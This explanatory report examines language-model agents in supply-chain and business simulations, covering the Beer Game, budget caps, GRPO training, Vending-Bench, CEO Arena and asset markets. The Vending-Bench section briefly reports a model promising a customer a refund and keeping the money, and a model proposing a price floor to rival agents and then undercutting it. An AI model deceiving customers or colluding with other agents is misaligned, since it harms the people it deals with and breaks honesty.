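Long and colleagues offer a second reason for the failure of voting, based on their theorems. Voting may make each decision more consistent, but unless it removes nearly all the variation, the chain amplifies the rest. The chain does amplify what remains, but that does not explain why voting had so little effect. In the simplified chain, the factory's decision-driven variance is proportional to the variance of the agents' errors. If voting had removed 90% of the error variance at every stage, the factory's decision-driven variance would also have fallen by 90%, from 55.9 to 5.6. Since voting barely changed the spread, either the votes were often close or the real chain does not behave like the simplified one.

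The second possibility is realistic because an agent may react abruptly to small changes. For example, a model might order 8 cases whenever there is no backlog and 20 whenever there is one. Its answers are consistent, so voting doesn't change them. But if one run has a single backorder and another has none, their next orders differ by 12 cases. In a chain of such agents, a small initial difference between runs can lead to as large a gap as a big one would. Voting then helps only if it prevents every initial difference.

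Abrupt reactions can only drive runs apart if the runs already differ in some way. If all runs began in the same state and every vote had the same winner each time, the runs would stay identical, so at least one vote must have gone differently. Close votes probably create the first differences, which the agents' abrupt reactions then enlarge.

Those first differences can appear even with the randomness turned off. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks its highest-scoring word, but the scores can vary between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them up, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why this affects users of commercial services. A server processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and it may do the additions in a different order when the batch size changes. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different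 scores depending on what other people send at the same moment.

Such differences are usually harmless, but according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), they can change the chosen word when the two best scores are close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examined their effect on the probabilities that models assign to words, using several models and types of chip. The effect was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding therefore matters most when a model is undecided, which is also when voting fails.

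Researchers could find out how much each mechanism contributes without running more full games. They could save the prompts from a few dozen weeks and run each one through the model 1,000 times. If the two most common orders often had similar shares of the responses, close votes would be a major cause. They could then change one figure in each prompt, such as raising a backlog from zero to one, and see how much the most common order changed. Large jumps would point to abrupt reactions. The two causes need different remedies, because a limit on order size can contain a jump but wouldn't settle a close vote between two modest orders.

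## Training and spending limits as remedies

Taking a vote among repeated answers did little to make the Qwen agents' runs more alike, so Long and colleagues tried two stronger measures: post-training, which trains an existing model further on a particular task, and the budget cap, which leaves the model unchanged. The table shows the results in the 25-week game with Qwen-3 4B in all four positions.

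| Set-up | Average cost | Coefficient of variation | Worst run | Worst run ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 | 1.8 |
| Budget cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 | 1.3 |
| Post-training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 | 1.4 |

The approximate figures are calculated from the cap's reported effects, a 22% cut in the average cost and a 45% cut in the worst cost. Relative to their average cost, the capped runs were as consistent as the trained model's. Training cut the average cost by 40%, almost twice as much as the cap did. Unlike training, the cap also required knowing how much customers would buy over the whole game.

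### Learning from cheaper games

Long and colleagues trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that the company DeepSeek first used to train a model in mathematics. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The current model plays several complete games. Its answers are partly random, so the games have different costs.
2. A program compares the costs of the games.
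3. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the decisions from cheaper games more likely and those from expensive games less likely.
4. A penalty keeps the new model close to the original one. The next round then starts with the new model.

The model learns without being told what the right order would have been. To judge whether a decision turned out better than expected, GRPO compares the result with the average for the group of games, whereas many other methods train a second model to predict costs.

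For one stage in one week, let r be the reward in game i, which is the cost with a minus sign in front. The advantage of that game's decision is

$$\mathrm{Adv}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \varepsilon}$$

where r̄ is the average reward across the group, s is the standard deviation (here dividing by the number of games, not by one less), and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a group has four games, and the table shows what the factory ordered in week 10 and what it paid from then on.

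| Game | Order in week 10 | Factory's cost from week 10 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 100 | +1.00 |
| B | 10 | 200 | +0.33 |
| C | 12 | 200 | +0.33 |
| D | 40 | 500 | −1.67 |

The average cost is 250 and the standard deviation is 150. Game A cost 150 less than average, so its advantage is 150/150, or 1. The update raises the probability of ordering 8 in the situation the factory faced in game A, and lowers the probability of ordering 40 in the situation it faced in game D.

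The program does this for every stage and week at once. With G games of T weeks and four stages, it tries to increase

$$\frac{1}{4GT}\sum_{i,k,t} \mathrm{Adv}_{k,t}^{(i)} \log \pi\big(y_{k,t}^{(i)} \mid x_{k,t}^{(i)}\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here x is the prompt for stage k in week t of game i, y is the model's response, and π is the probability that the model gives that response. The last term is the penalty for drifting from the original model, and β sets its strength. Suppose the original model orders 8 cases with a probability of 60% and 20 cases with a probability of 40%. If training moves these to 90% and 10%, the distance D is 0.23. If it moves them to 99% and 1%, the distance is 0.46. The penalty thus discourages training from making the model completely certain on the basis of a few good games. (Long and colleagues describe it as optional,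 so it is unclear how much it contributed to their results.)

Dividing by the standard deviation limits how heavily training penalizes a disastrous game. If game D had cost 50,000 instead of 500, its advantage would have fallen only from −1.67 to −1.73, the lowest value possible in a group of four. The other three games would each have had an advantage of about 0.58, with almost no difference between A and B. The method therefore doesn't give extra weight to the rare, very expensive runs that a firm would most want to avoid. The worst runs still became much cheaper, probably because better ordering in general also prevents most disasters.

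### Which costs a decision answers for

In mathematics, GRPO compares different answers to the same question, but in the Beer Game the four factories may be in very different situations by week 10. The factory in game D may have ordered 40 cases that week because its distributor had just asked for 40, and the expensive mistake may have happened in week 6. The week 10 order still gets an advantage of −1.67. Such errors should partly cancel out over many games, but they slow learning.

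Long and colleagues tried four kinds of reward to deal with this. They counted the costs of either the whole chain or only the stage that made the decision, and did so either for the whole game or only from the week of the decision onwards. If a stage pays 10, 40 and 20 in a three-week game, counting its costs for the whole game gives all three decisions a reward of −70, while counting them from each decision onwards gives −70, −60 and −20. The second method makes more sense because an order can't change what the stage has already paid.

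The best results, including the 952 in the table, came from counting each stage's own costs from the week of the decision onwards. Even this version gives no useful reward for the final orders of a game. With a three-week delay, an order placed in the last three weeks arrives after the game ends, so it can't affect that stage's own costs.

### Training on one kind of demand, testing on another

The model never saw the standard Beer Game demand during training. Long and colleagues generated two other kinds:

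- Poisson demand: the average for a game is between 5 and 20 cases a week, and weekly purchases vary around it. At an average of 9, they typically differ from it by 3.
- Truncated normal demand: the average is between 8 and 20, the standard deviation is between 2 and 6, and no week falls below 0 or above 50.

They could use either kind or switch between them. In both, the average stays the same throughout a game, and purchases in one week don't help predict purchases in the next. The model's training therefore never included a lasting jump like the standard step from four cases to eight. Demand in the first four weeks of the test was also lower than any average in its training, so the model can't have done well by memorising the test.

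The training may still have suited the test unusually well. *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (2017), an earlier attempt to train a program for the game, notes that an order-up-to rule is the best policy for each stage under the game's conditions. When average demand never changes, that rule can amount to steady ordering, which also keeps costs low in the standard test. Demand that kept rising for 25 weeks would be a harder test, because a stage that repeats the last order never builds up the extra stock it needs.

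Long and colleagues also describe the training inconsistently. They say that the games in a group share the same environment, but also that each game has its own average demand. If the average differs within a group, the program may compare a game in which customers bought 6 cases a week with one in which they bought 18. Some decisions would then look good or bad because of the difference in demand.

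### How much the training achieved

The average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, a drop about eight times its standard error over 30 runs and too large to be luck in the test games. The standard deviation fell from 406 to about 124. Even the trained agents' worst run, at 1,353, cost less than the best student team's 25-week game. No stage ordered 100 cases or more in any week, but that is a loose limit when customers buy eight.

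Training improved the model's ordering a lot, but steady ordering, at a calculated 528, would probably still beat it on this demand pattern.

The 30 test runs appear to come from a single trained model. They show how much that model's results vary, but not how much the results would change if the training were repeated with different random games. A firm that repeated the procedure might get a better or worse model.

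Long and colleagues conclude that the instability came from a lack of specialised training and is not an inherent result of randomness in language models. The improvement after training supports the first claim. But reinforcement learning can also reduce the randomness itself by concentrating a model's answers on fewer order quantities. Training could therefore have made the runs more alike just by making the model consistently choose one of two orders that had been almost equally likely before. Running the same saved prompts many times through the model before and after training would show how far its answers had narrowed.

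### One model for four stages

All four positions shared one model during training, so what the model learned as the factory also changed how it ordered as the retailer. Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each position, and these did worse than the untrained model.

They say that post-training brings the largest gains when system-level feedback is available. This sounds like a reward based on the total cost of the chain, but their main results did not use one. When the wholesaler ordered too much and the distributor ran out of beer, the distributor's backorders did not count against the wholesaler's decision. Each of the four stages can affect the costs of all four, which makes 16 effects, and the reward included only the four effects of stages on themselves. (Some of the others come back indirectly, since a wholesaler that empties its supplier's shelves later has to wait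 for its own beer.)

A system-wide reward therefore can't explain the gain. Pooled experience is the more likely cause. The shared model learned from four times as many decisions per game and from a much wider range of situations. A retailer's model trained alone is exposed only to fairly steady customer demand. The four separate models also had to adjust to partners that were changing in different ways at the same time. For example, a factory's model might have learned to allow for a distributor's excessive orders just as the distributor was learning to order less.

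Two further experiments could distinguish these explanations. Researchers could give the separate models four times as many games, so that each learned from as many decisions as the shared one. If they still did badly, having fewer decisions to learn from would not be the main reason. Researchers could also train separate models on the cost of the whole chain. If that removed the problem, the original ones had probably learned to lower their own costs at their partners' expense.

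The stages of a real supply chain usually belong to different companies, which would be reluctant to pool their records. They may not have to, because the training used only simulated games and invented demand. One company could simulate all four stages and train a shared model by itself. It would then need to test that model alongside partners that use something else, because in these experiments the trained model worked only with copies of itself.

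### How the budget cap works

For the second remedy, Long and colleagues gave every agent a fixed budget, and no order could exceed the money it had left. They compare this cap to a brake on panic buying. When an agent runs short of beer and tries to place a huge order, the cap forces a smaller one, so the next agent up the chain has less to overreact to.

The savings in the 20-week game were large for three of the four models.

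| Model | No help | With budget cap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | −25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | −39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,235 | −41% |
| Qwen model | 728 | 708 | −3% |

The savings for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick are too large to be due to chance. GPT-5 mini's saving is two to three times its typical error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The Qwen model saved only 20, which could easily be due to chance.

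Llama 4 Maverick's standard deviation fell by about half, from 956 to about 460. Its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, fell less, from 46% to 37%, because the average also fell.

The cap helped the Qwen agents much more in the longer game, where it saved 22%. Without a cap, their costs climbed steeply after week 20, so the cap had more waste to prevent. The two games may also have used different Qwen models.

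A cap on total spending limits how much an agent can over-order, but doesn't stop it from over-ordering. Customers buy 184 cases in 25 weeks, and Long and colleagues set the budget at twice total customer demand, which presumably allows each stage 368 cases. Suppose an agent orders sensibly until week 7, using 40 cases of its allowance, and then asks for 60 cases every week. It can place five of these large orders before the budget runs out. Without the cap, it would order 1,120 cases by week 25. The cap prevents most of the excess, but still allows an agent to order twice as much beer as customers buy.

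It also works in only one direction. An agent that orders too little runs up backorders, and a spending limit does nothing about that.

If the prompt told agents about their budget, they may have ordered less from the start, before the cap blocked anything. The records of blocked orders would show how much of the saving came from enforcing the cap. If the program rarely blocked an order, mentioning the budget in the prompt might work almost as well as enforcement.

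### A limit set with hindsight

A firm can't know total customer demand in advance, so it would have to base a budget of twice that total on a forecast. A firm setting the budget after four weeks of the standard game would have seen customers buying four cases a week, so it would have expected demand of 100 cases over 25 weeks and allowed each stage 200.

That would have been just enough for the retailer. Under the order-up-to rule from the first section, it needs 184 cases to replace what it sells and 16 more to raise its target from 24 to 40 for the higher sales, a total of 200. The wholesaler has to supply those 200 cases and raise its own target by 16, so it needs at least 216. The distributor needs at least 232 and the factory at least 248. The wholesaler, distributor and factory would therefore have run out of money while ordering sensibly. None of the four totals would have reached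 the limit under the budget that Long and colleagues used.

A bigger surge would cause trouble at the retailer too. Suppose customers start buying 16 cases a week in week 5 and continue to do so, and the budget is again 200. The retailer doesn't panic and orders exactly what customers buy, and the wholesaler always delivers in full. By week 15 the retailer has ordered 192 cases. It can order 8 in week 16 and nothing after that. Three weeks later the deliveries dry up:

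| Week | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Retailer receives | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra backorders caused by the cap | 0 | 8 | 24 | 40 | 56 | 72 | 88 | 104 |

By week 25, the cap has added 392 to the retailer's costs, more than the roughly 350 it saved the whole chain of Qwen agents on average. The backlog is still growing by 16 cases a week. If the firm had known about the surge, it would have set the budget at 704, and the cap would have had no effect.

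The 22% figure therefore shows how much a well-chosen spending cap can save in a game whose demand is known. To find out how much a firm could expect to save, researchers would have to set the cap from past sales, then test it on demand that sometimes stays level and sometimes surges.

Other limits need less foresight. Long and colleagues mention a maximum order size and a rule that stops new orders once stock passes a threshold. A firm could tie the threshold to recent sales, so that it rises when customer demand really surges. For example, the firm could block any order that would raise its inventory position above eight weeks of customer purchases.

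But this rule would have allowed the factory in the first section's example to brew its 68 cases. The factory owed so much beer to the distributor that brewing 68 would have raised its position to only 56, below the limit of 64. A maximum order size of 40 would have prevented the 68-case order, but it could also block a justified order in a large surge.

A spending limit also changes the best way to order. *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* points out that the order-up-to rule is the best policy for a stage only when, among other conditions, the size of its orders is unrestricted. An agent with a fixed budget may do better to save some of it for later, so deciding how much to order is harder than it was without the limit.

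Even so, a cap is more widely usable because a firm can add it to any model, including one it can use only through another company's service, whereas training requires a way to change the model's parameters. Long and colleagues report that combining the two remedies gave the most reliable results. This makes sense, because training reduces the number of bad orders and a cap limits the cost of those that remain.

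### Guidance from a person

A third approach changes only the prompt. *InvAgent* (2024), an earlier system in which language models managed a supply chain, included in its prompt a human-written "golden rule" that the goods a stage has on order should always equal "expected downstream orders + backlog". The prompt also included instructions to allow for lead times and spread large orders over several rounds.

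Rules like this are easy to misread. If customers buy eight cases a week and delivery takes three weeks, a stage needs 24 cases on order. A model that takes "expected downstream orders" to mean one week's orders would keep only eight on order and receive fewer than three a week. Even when read correctly, the rule leaves out stock already on the shelf. It stops a surplus from growing but doesn't use it up, so an agent with 40 surplus cases that followed only this rule could pay to store them for the rest of the game.

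In *Socratic Iterative Reasoning*, Boussioux, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a person guide the model through a structured dialogue and refine its reasoning over several rounds, instead of writing one rule. They aimed to find a form of prompt that leads to more reliable decisions.

They tested the method in a 36-week Beer Game with several agents and compared it with three alternatives. One was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, without extra help. The others were retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work through intermediate steps before it answers.

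Boussioux and colleagues report that their method reduced both total costs and the variability of orders, especially at the distributor and the factory, and made decisions more consistent than those of unaided GPT-4o. They found that retrieval did a poor job of integrating the knowledge it supplied, and that chain-of-thought prompting gave only limited guidance. The abstract does not give the size of these effects, so it is hard to say how the method compares with a 22% saving from a cap or a 40% saving from training.

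The gains at the distributor and factory are encouraging, because differences between agents' runs are largest there. But the method adds a person's knowledge as well as a procedure. Someone who understands the Beer Game could steer the dialogue towards counting beer already on order, and might get a similar result by writing that advice into the prompt. A fair test would give the same person the same time to write an ordinary prompt, then compare the two methods over many identical runs.

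It is also unclear whether newer models would benefit as much. In tests by Long and colleagues, rewording the goal lowered GPT-4o mini's costs but raised those of the Qwen agents. A prompt that a person refined in dialogue with GPT-4o could therefore make a different model perform worse, and the firm might have to repeat the dialogue each time it changed models.

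## Simulated companies and sudden shocks

The budget cap made the Qwen agents' results more consistent from run to run. But a cap based on early sales could block sensible orders when demand surges, so an agent that produces similar results in identical runs can still fail when conditions change.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose two agents each run a simulated company three times. The first earns 98, 100 and 102, and the second earns 70, 100 and 130. In three more runs, demand collapses halfway through. The first agent earns 19, 20 and 21, and the second earns 60, 90 and 120. A firm that expects crises would do better with the second agent, even though the first looks safer in the runs without a collapse.

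Agents running a simulated company have more to decide than they do in the Beer Game, including prices, products and investment. Some of these simulations include a crisis instead of a single rise in demand.

### A car company in a pandemic

In 2024, Mudassir, Munir and colleagues at the University of Cambridge compared GPT-4o with people in a simulation of the American car industry. They described the results in a *Harvard Business Review* article, which The Lowdown Blog's *Can gen AI really outperform human CEOs* (2024) reprints. The 344 participants were students at universities in Central and South Asia and senior executives at a South Asian bank. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024), Mudassir founded the company that designed the simulation.

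Each round represented a year and offered more than 500,000 combinations of decisions. Players had to maximise the company's market value and keep their jobs for as long as possible. A virtual board set performance targets and could fire them.

GPT-4o played after the people had finished, and Mudassir and colleagues compared it with the two best students and two executives. It did better than they did on nearly every measure, and it passed the best student in market share and profitability three rounds ahead. According to TechSpot, Mudassir gave the example of car design, where the model weighed parts, price and customer preferences against each other, while people let their own taste influence the result.

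The game also included shocks like those of the Covid-19 pandemic, which shifted demand, drove down prices and strained supply chains. The best students could adjust because they had avoided rigid contracts, limited the risk from unsold stock and grown cautiously. GPT-4o had kept pursuing growth and profit after its early successes, and the board fired it sooner than the students. The executives also chased growth until the market collapsed, and the board fired them sooner than the students too, although TechSpot reports that they lasted longer than GPT-4o.

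### An unknown number of runs

Mudassir and colleagues don't state how many games GPT-4o played. They write that the board fired the model more often than it fired the top human players, which implies several games, but readers can't tell how many times the model failed or how much its games differed from each other.

The choice of opponents makes the early dismissal hard to interpret. Suppose GPT-4o played once and was exactly as good at keeping its job as the average participant. At least two of the 344 people would still outlast it more than 99% of the time. Being fired before the two best students is therefore what we'd expect from an average player. The same choice makes GPT-4o's lead in profit and market share more impressive, because it came against strong players. (heise online's *AI as boss* describes the two executives as the best of their group as well.)

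The experiment also doesn't establish why GPT-4o failed. The article attributes the failure to a fixation on short-term results, but TechSpot reports that Mudassir later said the model "did not have enough information on how to react in time". A firm could address the first problem with different instructions and the second with better data. To tell which explanation was right, the researchers would have needed to run games with extra information. They would also have needed games without the crash, to check whether the board would have fired GPT-4o anyway.

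One 2024 model ran this company well until a crash, then lost its job before two very good students did. This result is too narrow to support a general claim that language models handle crises worse than people.

### A shrinking market and 249 MBA students

Allen and McDonald (2026) used a much larger human sample in a later study, *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* They tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a business-school simulation, and compared them with the first games of 249 MBA students at a leading American university.

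The player manages a battery manufacturer for eight years. At the start, an established battery brings in about 80% of revenue, and a new technology brings in the rest. Around year 4, cheaper foreign competition reduces sales of the established battery. Good management can soften this downturn but can't prevent it. The new technology can grow very fast, but only after several years of investment, so a player who waits for the downturn before investing is probably too late.

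The player can be fired here too. Each year the player forecasts sales, and the game ends if actual sales fall 50% short of the forecast. It also ends after three consecutive years of losses, or if sales are more than 20% below forecast for more than three years. The forecast also sets the research budget, at 3% of expected revenue, so an optimistic forecast funds more research but raises the risk of dismissal, especially during the downturn.

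Allen and McDonald combine three results into one score: total profit, total revenue, and the new technology's revenue in the final year. (They leave that last amount out of total revenue to avoid counting it twice.) They rescale each result so that the worst game in the data gets 0 and the best gets 1, then take the average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \frac{x_j - \min_j}{\max_j - \min_j}$$

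OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest score, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the students' average. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were stronger on most other tests, scored below that average. These three made high profits but invested little in the new technology and tended to lose the job earlier. GPT-5 at one point paused all research on the new technology, according to its own explanation, "due to long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements".

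GPT-4o also scored above the MBA average, even though this game has a built-in downturn. This is another reason not to generalise from the Cambridge result, although the two games are very different and outscoring an average student is easier than outlasting the two best students.

### Was profit the wrong goal?

The ranking depends on how Allen and McDonald weight the three results. Suppose one company has the highest profit, a revenue result of 0.2 and nothing from the new technology. Its score is (1 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or 0.4. A company with 0.6 on each result scores 0.6 and ranks higher, but the first company would win if only profit counted. The players did not know the weights or whether they should maximise profit, revenue or growth, so GPT-5 may have chosen a different goal.

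Allen and McDonald checked this by rerunning the models with instructions that emphasised the new technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly, and still scored below what the smaller models had scored with the original instructions. A misunderstanding about the goal therefore doesn't fully explain their low scores. Under the same new instructions, o3-mini invested too much in the new technology, neglected the old one and lost the job much earlier. As in the Beer Game, a change of wording that helped one model harmed another.

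In an easier version of the test where nobody can be dismissed, GPT-5 and o3 again made high profits but earned little from the new technology, so early dismissals can't be the whole explanation either.

Models' training data might have included material about the simulation. When Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed answers that matched public teaching materials. The researchers therefore renamed the company, its products and its customers, and rewrote the introduction. None of the six models gave useful advice when asked about the renamed company.

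The comparison with people has weaknesses too. The students were taking a course on how new technologies displace old ones, which probably prepared them for this game. They played on their own time, and some may have used AI despite instructions not to. But they had only one to two hours and had not played before, so the comparison is still much more informative than a comparison with four selected people.

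The simulation has no randomness, so the same decisions always give the same result. Any spread between a model's games therefore comes from differences in its decisions. The spread among students also includes differences in skill, as it did among the Georgia Tech teams.

### A year with a vending machine

In Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety-testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Its score is the money it has at the end. The second version added suppliers that try to cheat the agent, deliveries that arrive late or not at all, and customers who demand refunds.

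The test's human benchmark is Andon Labs' estimate that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, not a result from a sample of people. dvmblog's *Evaluating long horizon agent performance* (2026) explains that the company calculated what an operator could make by finding the most lucrative products, bargaining hard and optimising stock. A first-time player might earn far less, so this benchmark may be too demanding, whereas the Georgia Tech students may have been too weak a benchmark for the Beer Game.

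Three models have earned between 6% and 13% of that sum. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives balances of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6.

*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) reported an average balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. In this version of the simulation, several agents compete for the same customers and can email each other, so the result isn't comparable with the earlier balances. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the competitors, proposed a minimum price to the others and soon sold below it.

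Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models but behaved more honestly. Claude Opus 4.6 had promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, while Andon Labs found no such deception by Opus 4.8. Dishonesty may have earned the older models some of their money, but the models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that honesty caused Opus 4.8's lower balance.

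Some poor results have simpler causes. According to dvmblog, GPT-5.1 trusted dishonest suppliers, paid for stock before it arrived and paid far too much for basic items such as cans of soda.

Each model's score is an average of five runs, so it doesn't show how much those runs varied or how supply problems affected them. An agent that loses $500 to a failed delivery and recovers within a week can finish with the same balance as one that gets every delivery but sets its prices too low all year.

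### Eight models in one market

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) puts eight agents, each running on a different model, in charge of competing companies for 500 simulated days. The companies start with identical resources, including $500,000 in cash, and sell the same three products to the same customers. Once a week, each agent can change its company's prices, restocking levels, marketing, research and production capacity. Each agent's conversation starts afresh every week, so it has to keep notes on its strategy.

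A company's result is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus the $516,000 its starting cash and stock were worth. In one run, GPT-6 Astra finished with $583,411 in cash and $817 in stock, a gain of $68,228.

The researchers used nine line-ups. One had all eight models, and in each of the others, a company that followed a fixed rule replaced a different model. They ran every line-up with three random seeds, numbers that determine the chance events in a simulation, to compare line-ups under the same underlying market conditions. This produced 27 markets and 216 company results, 24 for each model and 24 for the fixed rule.

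The fixed rule never changes its prices or restocking levels and spends small, constant amounts on development, marketing and service as long as it has enough cash. A second comparison company takes no action, so it keeps its starting prices and restocking levels and spends nothing on marketing or development. Neither company represents a person, and no people took part, so the results can't show whether agents run a company better than a human manager would.

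The first two columns of figures cover all three seeds. The last two cover one seed and show how much more or less each model earned than the comparison companies did in its place. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Company run by | Average result | Bankruptcies in 24 runs | Compared with fixed rule | Compared with no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +117 | 0 | +129 | +230 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +98 | 0 | +145 | +246 |
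| Qwen 3.8 Max | +8 | 0 | +33 | +133 |
| Fixed rule | −47 | 0 | | |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −115 | 1 | −79 | +48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −120 | 0 | −55 | +49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159 | 3 | −106 | +39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314 | 3 | −245 | −132 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −435 | 9 | −460 | −338 |

Only three models made money on average, and five did worse than the fixed rule. Claude Sonnet 5 and Doubao Seed 1.8 would have lost less by doing nothing. Of the 216 companies, 145 lost money and 16 went bankrupt. The comparison with doing nothing is the least certain part of the table, because the company that took no action played only once in each model's place.

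### Consistent losses and changed rivals

Yan and colleagues repeated all nine line-ups twice with one of the seeds, which kept the market's underlying conditions fixed and showed how much results vary because of the agents' decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol's average gain was $87,000, $17,000 and $67,000 in the three sets of runs. On average, Qwen 3.8 Max lost $20,000, gained $26,000 and lost $52,000, so its small overall profit could easily have been a loss. Doubao Seed 1.8 did badly every time, with average losses between $431,000 and $460,000.

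The fixed rule performed very differently when conditions changed. Yan and colleagues chose it by testing 24 possible rules in markets where all the rivals also followed simple rules. It gained at least $49,000 on each of six seeds, and averaged a gain of $79,000 on the three seeds not used to choose it. Against language models, it lost an average of $47,000, even though it had fewer rivals, which should have helped. Since the rule itself did not change, the models' behaviour is the most likely reason for the losses.

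The models also differed in how they affected their rivals. When GPT-6 Astra replaced the fixed rule, it earned $116,000 more than the rule had, and its seven rivals together did $350,000 better. GPT-5.6 Sol earned $132,000 more than the rule, but its rivals did $221,000 worse. One possible reason is that Sol won more customers, while Astra's rivals cut their spending by more than they lost in sales. Effects on individual rivals were mostly unstable. The average effect was larger than its standard deviation over five comparisons for only four of the 56 pairs of models.

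### Bankruptcy without a shock

Two of the bankruptcies were unrelated to a crisis. On day 105 of one run, Doubao Seed 1.8 raised its restocking levels for two products to 10,000 units each. A company without extra capacity can ship only 60 units a day, so shipping that much of either product alone would have taken more than five months. The next day the company spent $469,372 on stock and had $57 left. It went bankrupt on day 110 with a warehouse full of unsold goods.

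The simulation already prevents companies from ordering stock they can't pay for. That limit didn't help, because the company could pay for the stock but not for its running costs afterwards. A useful budget cap would have to leave some cash in reserve.

In another run, DeepSeek V4 Pro set daily spending to $75,000 on development and $63,450 on marketing. Its company ran out of money in three days, before the next weekly decision. The agent may have converted dollars to cents twice, since agents enter amounts in cents and a hundredth of these budgets would be a plausible $750 and $635 a day. A program could catch such an error by blocking any budget that would use up the company's cash before the next decision.

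GPT-6 Astra did well partly by avoiding such commitments, repeatedly cutting stock and capacity that it didn't need. It could also plan for the simulation's known end date. In the run that ended with a gain of $68,228, it stopped restocking on day 491 and sold most of what it had left. A real company that stopped restocking would soon have nothing to sell. Sterman hid the end of his Beer Game to keep players from running down their stock in this way.

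Market conditions change only mildly during the 500 days. Demand moves at random between four phases that last 60 days on average. It is 10% below normal in the weakest phase and 35% above normal in the strongest, so even a move straight from the strongest to the weakest would reduce demand by only a third. Yan and colleagues note that they have not tested whether the ranking holds under other patterns of demand, delays or cash limits.

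### Measuring recovery

The final results in CEO Arena and Vending-Bench 2 cover a whole run, as does most of the score in Back Bay Battery. They can't show how an agent performed before, during and after a disruption. To measure this, researchers could save the simulation just before a shock and continue it several times with the shock and several times without. The average difference between the two sets of runs would be the shock's effect on that agent's profit.

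Suppose a company earns 10 a month without a shock, and demand collapses in month 4. The table shows its profits under two agents.

| Month | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent A | 10 | −5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent B | 10 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The shock costs the company 25 under either agent, so its balance at the end of month 7 is the same. But agent A makes a loss at first and recovers fully in month 6, while agent B never makes a loss but hasn't recovered by month 7. A company with little cash might go bankrupt under agent A, but one with large reserves would be better off with it.

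This test would still measure preparation and reaction together. The best Cambridge students survived the crash partly because they had avoided rigid contracts beforehand. Researchers could separate the two by giving every agent the same company at the moment of the shock. If GPT-4o took over a top student's company just before the crash and kept its job as long as the student did, then poor preparation probably caused its early dismissal in the original simulation.

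## Simulated asset markets and towns

When one agent took over a company in CEO Arena, its rivals' results changed too. In a larger simulation, such effects can spread through a whole economy. Every agent may do its own task well while the group produces a price bubble or a town where money stops moving. This is emergent instability, a collective outcome that nobody could predict from one agent's success at its task. Ordering errors that grow along a supply chain are a simple case. Asset markets are better for comparing agents with people, because economists have long run the same laboratory markets with human players.

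### A market that runs on forecasts

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, rebuilt a market that Hommes and colleagues had tested on people in 2008. Six players each advise a pension fund. In each of 50 periods they forecast an asset's price, and higher forecasts lead the funds to buy more of it. The price in period t is

$$p_t = \frac{\bar{p}^{\,e}_{t+1} + 3}{1.05}$$

where p̄ᵉ is the players' average forecast for the next period, 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects the 5% interest on cash. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05, or 60. This is the asset's fundamental value, meaning what it is worth for its dividends alone. Players know the dividend and the interest rate, so they could work this out, but they don't know the equation or what the others forecast.

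If everyone forecasts 100 instead, the price is 98, so shared forecasts nearly come true. Players earn up to 1,300 points a period for accuracy and nothing if they miss by more than 7. If five players keep forecasting 80 and the sixth keeps forecasting 60, the price settles at 75.9. The five miss by about 4 and earn 848 points each. The sixth earns nothing, even though 60 is the asset's value.

The human results come from six markets of six people. Five of the markets had a bubble, which Saxena and colleagues define as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. They then tested 15 language models, with the same model in all six positions. The table shows some of the results, with prices calculated from the reported overpricing.

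| Players | Markets | Share with a bubble | Average price | Average peak price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 83% | 204 | 790 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 430 | 913 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 255 | 919 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 187 | 428 |
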